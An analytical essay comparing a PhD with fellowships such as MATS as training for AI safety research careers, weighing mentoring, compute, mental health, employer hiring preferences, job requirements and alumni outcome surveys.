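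Gleave wrote in an essay with colleagues that mentors' time is hard to come by. Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One replied that the popularity of programmes like MATS and Astra showed that many researchers were keen to mentor people, at least for half an hour a week. Another pointed out that this mentoring lasts only a few months, while developing good research taste probably takes years. The first agreed that MATS was no replacement for a PhD, but guessed that many mentors would happily continue afterwards. A fellow whose mentor continues gets much of what a good supervisor provides, but without the guaranteed funding of a PhD.

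Some of what a PhD teaches comes from having little help. *What's the causal effect of a PhD* is partly a first-hand account by a PhD student who had to do most of the work on first-author papers alone. The student became much more comfortable thinking about a problem with nobody to ask, and found it easier to get into new topics. A fellow who meets a mentor weekly and has a research manager gets less practice at this. But the student noticed the change in comfort during the first year, and many MATS fellowships last at least that long with the extension. People may therefore be able to learn to work alone in less than five years, even if they need that long to learn to set an agenda.

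### Which research can universities do?

Universities can't do some kinds of research. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. Academics also can't inspect the internals of the most advanced closed models or use unreleased ones. Someone who wants to study how companies train their largest models has to work somewhere that has access to them. But access varies within companies too, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

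Much safety research doesn't need a large compute budget. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls compute "a medium-sized deal" and lists mechanistic interpretability, benchmark creation and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) as areas where it matters less. Running existing models and fine-tuning them (training them a little further on new data) costs much less than training one from scratch. Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but then someone with a larger budget has to like the idea enough to try it at scale.

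Theory suits universities best. It needs hardly any compute, and its results may take years to find a use, if they ever do. Theorists also have no experiments to correct a bad idea, so they depend more on a mentor's judgement and need it for longer. Finding a supervisor may be the hard part. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* expected academics to prefer working on interpretability and robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unusual conditions) over alignment itself. The same person thought publishable projects might distract academics from the core problems but might also bring more rigour.

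A fellowship's compute budget may support more experiments of moderate size than a university's. Universities differ too, so it makes sense for PhD applicants to ask how much compute a particular research group has.

### Is the strain specific to PhDs?

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that PhDs harm students' mental health on average and that studies support this. It describes working alone on hard problems for months without encouragement, then having reviewers reject the paper for stupid reasons or another group publish the same result first. This harm can also make someone less productive for years afterwards, so it counts against a PhD even for people who care only about their impact.

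Gleave and colleagues agree that graduate students' mental health is "notoriously bad", but in the comments Gleave blamed much of it on the work of becoming a research lead, since trying to create something new with little feedback is hard anywhere. Gleave's impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may be doing as badly as PhD students, while people in more structured jobs often do better. To test this, rates of depression or anxiety among PhD students would have to be compared with rates among other people doing open-ended research. If Gleave is right, someone who skips the PhD but still tries to become a research lead will avoid less of the strain than they hope.

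People can find out some of this about themselves beforehand. Gleave suggests trying research at a university first, by writing a thesis or working briefly as a research assistant. The other author points out that enjoying a master's thesis is limited evidence, because a PhD is longer and often has a different topic and supervisor. A fellowship offers much more support than a PhD, so it may not show how someone would cope with being stuck for two years.

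### Is there room for more research leads?

Gleave and colleagues say that most roles in AI safety don't require a PhD, and that the field may not need new research agendas. If current approaches are more or less good enough, the most valuable work may be to implement and scale them. People who expect this have much less reason to spend years learning to generate ideas.

In a comment on another copy of Gleave and colleagues' essay, Ryan Carey, a research lead, agreed with almost all of it but thought there was a different problem, too few good jobs for people with their own agendas. Large funders mostly wanted proposals in a few areas, smaller ones took months to decide and paid for a year at a time, and academic posts meant moving, teaching a lot and earning much less than a research contributor. Carey was tempted to leave the field for a while.

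Gleave called this an important point and replied that demand for research leads was huge, but that the people hiring and funding them often had narrow interests and little time to understand unfamiliar work. Carey wanted an organisation that would hire research leads whatever their agenda. Another commenter, L Rudolf L, doubted this could work well, because the best judges of a new researcher are usually people in the same area, who tend to favour agendas like their own.

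These comments date from March 2024, and Gleave expected the shortage of grantmakers' time to ease somewhat, but the problem still affects the choice of training. A PhD gives people several years to develop an agenda that no funder has asked for, but they may have to find someone to pay for it when they graduate. A fellow who builds on a mentor's agenda starts with at least one established researcher who thinks the work is worth doing.

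## What do employers value, and what do the outcome data show?

A mentor who thinks a fellow's work is worth doing can also help the fellow get hired. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the people they needed. A candidate's biggest advantage was having worked with someone at the organisation, or with a trusted colleague who would recommend them. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

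Employers rely on this because they are short of senior researchers. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the supervision gets worse, so even organisations with money to hire turn away promising people who would need training. They want people who can work almost alone from the start, and a bad hire takes up supervision time they don't have. Ordinary academic references are little help, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

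A fellowship suits this way of hiring because mentors watch fellows work for months, and many mentors work at the organisations that fellows want to join. PhD students can get the same kind of reference by writing a paper with a safety researcher or doing an internship, but they have to arrange it themselves.

Mentors at MATS seem to choose fellows in a similar way. For summer 2026, they ranked 20% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7% of those who didn't, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The gap was smaller for academic referees in AI (11% against 7%). The reference itself may not be the cause, since people with a referee in safety have usually worked in safety already.

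The interviewees also complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. The MATS extension should help, because it gives mentors up to another year to find out. But some organisations wanted a four-week trial, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. A trial that short would produce little research and probably teach very little.

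Employers also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, with separate judgements of research taste, speed, communication and independence. These separate judgements may be less informative than employers hope. Mentors at MATS already rate fellows on several qualities, and MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in those ratings.

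These interviews suggest that fellowships are useful mainly for getting hired. They also suggest that longer training is better preparation for the job itself, because employers want independence and three months is not much time to develop it. A PhD gives people years to practise working independently, but graduates whose supervisors are unknown in AI safety may lack a reference that safety organisations trust.

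MATS has an interest in this conclusion. It picked the organisations, and John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote them up for MATS in a report that ends by inviting donations. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't give counts for most findings. Some findings are awkward for MATS, though, which makes them more believable. One is the complaint about three-month projects. Another is that frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) said they mostly fill one kind of safety job from their existing engineering staff. These jobs involve building safety measures into products without making the products worse in other ways, and they require years of software engineering experience, which neither a fellowship nor a PhD provides.

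### How does automation change what employers want?

At the time of the MATS interviews, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, many of them as research contributors. But employers expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years, and to care more about research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years.

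Some teams at frontier companies are moving towards AI agents that build entire software features on their own. Senior engineers get much more out of these tools than juniors do, because they notice when the AI has designed something badly. Juniors tend to accept the bad design, and someone has to rewrite it later. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the MATS-sponsored podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was more optimistic. Introducing an interview with Ryan Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said coding agents were beginning to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Both views could be right, because if anyone can run an experiment with an agent's help, more people can do research even though fewer can get hired just for running experiments.

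This strengthens the case for any training that builds research taste, but a PhD may take too long. A student who starts in September 2027 will probably graduate around 2033, after the period that employers were describing. By then AI may be choosing the experiments too, as the AI Futures Project expects. Automation therefore strengthens the case for a PhD only if AI takes over executing research fairly soon but takes much longer to learn judgement. Someone who finishes a fellowship in 2028, on the other hand, will be looking for a junior job just when employers expect to offer fewer of them.

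Employers may also be wrong about what they will want. A reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up and was told that nobody had formally checked. The reader also worried that jobs for people with new agendas might never appear. The reply gave some reason for that worry: most organisations were founded by one person with a new agenda, and everyone else works on it. Employers can value research taste more highly and still have very few posts for people who want to set their own direction. In the meantime, companies are more likely to demand better taste from the people who run experiments than to create such posts.

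### Which jobs ask for a PhD?

Job advertisements are a rough check on what employers say in interviews, although they set minimum requirements and don't show who gets hired. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and states that candidates need no formal credentials. They should have significant engineering experience and some AI research experience. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), published at the end of June, had almost the same terms. For another alignment job, Anthropic suggests a master's degree or PhD, or equivalent experience.

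The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked for no degree in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job posting, which closed in June 2026. It wanted a record of high-quality work, which could include blog posts, and the ability to supervise AI agents and check their output. Research scientists also needed good research taste and the ability to write a convincing research proposal. The institute listed MATS or similar training as a useful signal and didn't mention PhDs.

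Google DeepMind's requirements vary more. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. A PhD in machine learning might well count towards the three years, whereas a three-month fellowship would add little. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) doesn't require a PhD either, but it does require experience working in a frontier AI research and development environment, which could exclude many fellows and PhD graduates.

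Two other research scientist posts at Google DeepMind do require a PhD or equivalent practical experience. *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) is for someone studying how AGI might affect politics, the economy and human relationships, and is open to people with doctorates in subjects from law to philosophy. *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI* (2026), which isn't specifically a safety job, also requires two years of leading a research agenda. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks for a PhD or equivalent experience for a post in its national security work.

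A PhD is rarely mandatory for these jobs, but it is the simplest way to meet some of the requirements. Applicants without one have to persuade the employer that their experience is equivalent, and a single fellowship probably won't be enough when the employer asks for a PhD.

A PhD is most clearly useful for becoming a professor, a job that almost always requires one. Professors can supervise PhD students, so a safety researcher who becomes a professor helps relieve the field's shortage of senior supervisors. A PhD and papers at mainstream conferences also make it easier to influence academics who have little contact with the AI safety community.

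In governance, a PhD helps most with research jobs. For policy jobs, the people MATS interviewed cared more about direct experience of government. They said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. They recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Neither a political science PhD nor a fellowship spent writing a policy paper alone would replace that experience. MATS interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical research, so the evidence here is weaker.

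A PhD can also help foreign researchers get visas, because universities normally sponsor student visas and some work visas favour people with advanced degrees. Fellows have less security. MATS wrote of its 2024 extension that foreigners could typically visit the United States for only three months, but could get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six. Almost half of the fellows in that extension worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. MATS now helps fellows with J-1 exchange visitor visas for the United States, but those who want to stay still need a sponsoring employer or university.

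### Where do fellows end up?

In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. At other times, MATS has left out the date and applied the figure to all alumni. That is a stronger claim because it includes recent fellows, who have had less time to find work. The announcements don't define what counts as working in AI safety.

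An earlier MATS survey suggests what the 80% might include. In 2024, 72 alumni responded, or 46% of those from the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers, who often depend on one grant after another, therefore made up more than a third of the combined 78%. If the 80% counts people in the same way, it measures how many alumni stay in the field rather than how many find jobs.

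The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 54% who didn't answer worked in safety, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. MATS said at the time that it was looking up where every former fellow worked, because the survey was incomplete. The newer 80% figure may come from that work, in which case nonresponse would affect it much less.

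A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. MATS reached 18 of the 36 fellows who took part in a four-month extension in 2024, about five months after it ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in a PhD and three had no job. Even if those 18 were a random half of the group, anywhere from 3 to 12 of the 36 could plausibly have been out of work. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did. MATS partly blamed a lack of backup plans, and in some cases a lack of technical skill or research experience. Most of the fellows who filled in a survey at the end of the extension were already worried about requirements such as three to five years of engineering experience.

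PhD programs seemed easier to get into for some of these fellows, and two of the four had a PhD as their first choice. The four may include people who were already PhD students before MATS, since MATS counts entering and continuing a PhD together. The follow-up took place in December 2024, when the field was smaller and the extension was shorter than now.

### What do fellows think they gained?

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 responses. An analysis of the results lists what respondents thought had helped them:

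| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni mention skills most often in this table, although according to the written conclusions, connections and a stronger CV dominate and skills come up less often. The conclusion makes more sense if the CV, connections and references are grouped as benefits that help people get hired, since together they have 75 mentions. But that depends on how one groups the answers, and the survey gives no reason to think that fellows learn little. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni said that MATS had helped them in job applications by improving their skills (49%) than by giving them credentials or achievements that employers could easily recognise (38%).

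The analysis is unsigned, but MATS almost certainly produced it. It uses MATS's internal application data and refers to a step done by "Sanyu", and Sanyu Rajakumar runs MATS's applications, according to the MATS staff profile. An AI agent may have done much of the writing, since the notes on one data problem end with "Saved to project memory". That might explain why nobody caught the mismatch.

The employment figures in the same analysis also look wrong. For the 106 respondents whose cohort was known, the MATS table implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations, but the conclusions give a share of 50–80% or more. The table also implies that about 81% worked at frontier laboratories, which is hard to believe even of an unusually successful group. In another call for applications, MATS counted just over 200 of its roughly 450 alumni at a list of employers that included Anthropic,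 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits.

The publication figures are more plausible, and they depend heavily on how long after MATS people answered. In the earlier cohorts, 64–100% of respondents had published something since MATS, compared with 33–40% in the two most recent cohorts, whose fellows had hardly had time to publish.

### Why can't these figures settle the choice?

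Nobody seems to have published a PhD figure comparable to MATS's 80%. Such a figure would show what share of the people who started a PhD hoping to work on AI safety, including those who dropped out, were doing so a few years later. The American figures on time to degree can't be used instead, because they cover every area of computer science and only people who finished. Data on the first jobs of AI PhDs in general can't be used either, because a graduate who joins an AI company may work on safety or on making its models more powerful.

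Even with a matching figure, a higher number for one route wouldn't show that it trains people better. MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, and those it accepts might have done well anyway. In the 2024 survey, 60% of respondents had a master's degree or a PhD as their highest qualification. Good PhD programmes are selective too, but they put more weight on academic record, while MATS considers whether someone's experience fits a particular safety agenda. People who apply to MATS have also already decided that they want to work on AI safety, so a high share of alumni in the field partly reflects that decision.

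The two routes also take different amounts of time. A fellow may still be between jobs five months after the fellowship ends, and a PhD student may still be writing the thesis five years after starting. A fairer comparison would check on both groups at the same intervals from the day they start, perhaps after two, five and eight years. The fellows would probably look better at first because most of the students would not have graduated.

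Some people would appear in both groups. A fifth of the alumni in the 2024 survey had a PhD, and others were partway through one. If someone does a PhD, then MATS, then joins a safety team, both MATS and the university can count them as a success.

Alumni's own estimates of what MATS changed don't solve the problem. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and people can't easily tell what they would have done otherwise. One respondent thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

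MATS has the data to run a better test by comparing people on its waiting list who never got a place with those who only just did. The list for summer 2026 had about 63 people. The two groups are probably similar, because applications are a poor guide to how well fellows do. In three recent cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The comparison would show what MATS adds to whatever people do instead, which for most of them won't be a PhD. Comparing fellowships and PhDs directly would require following people who had offers from both and chose differently, and finding enough of them could take many years.
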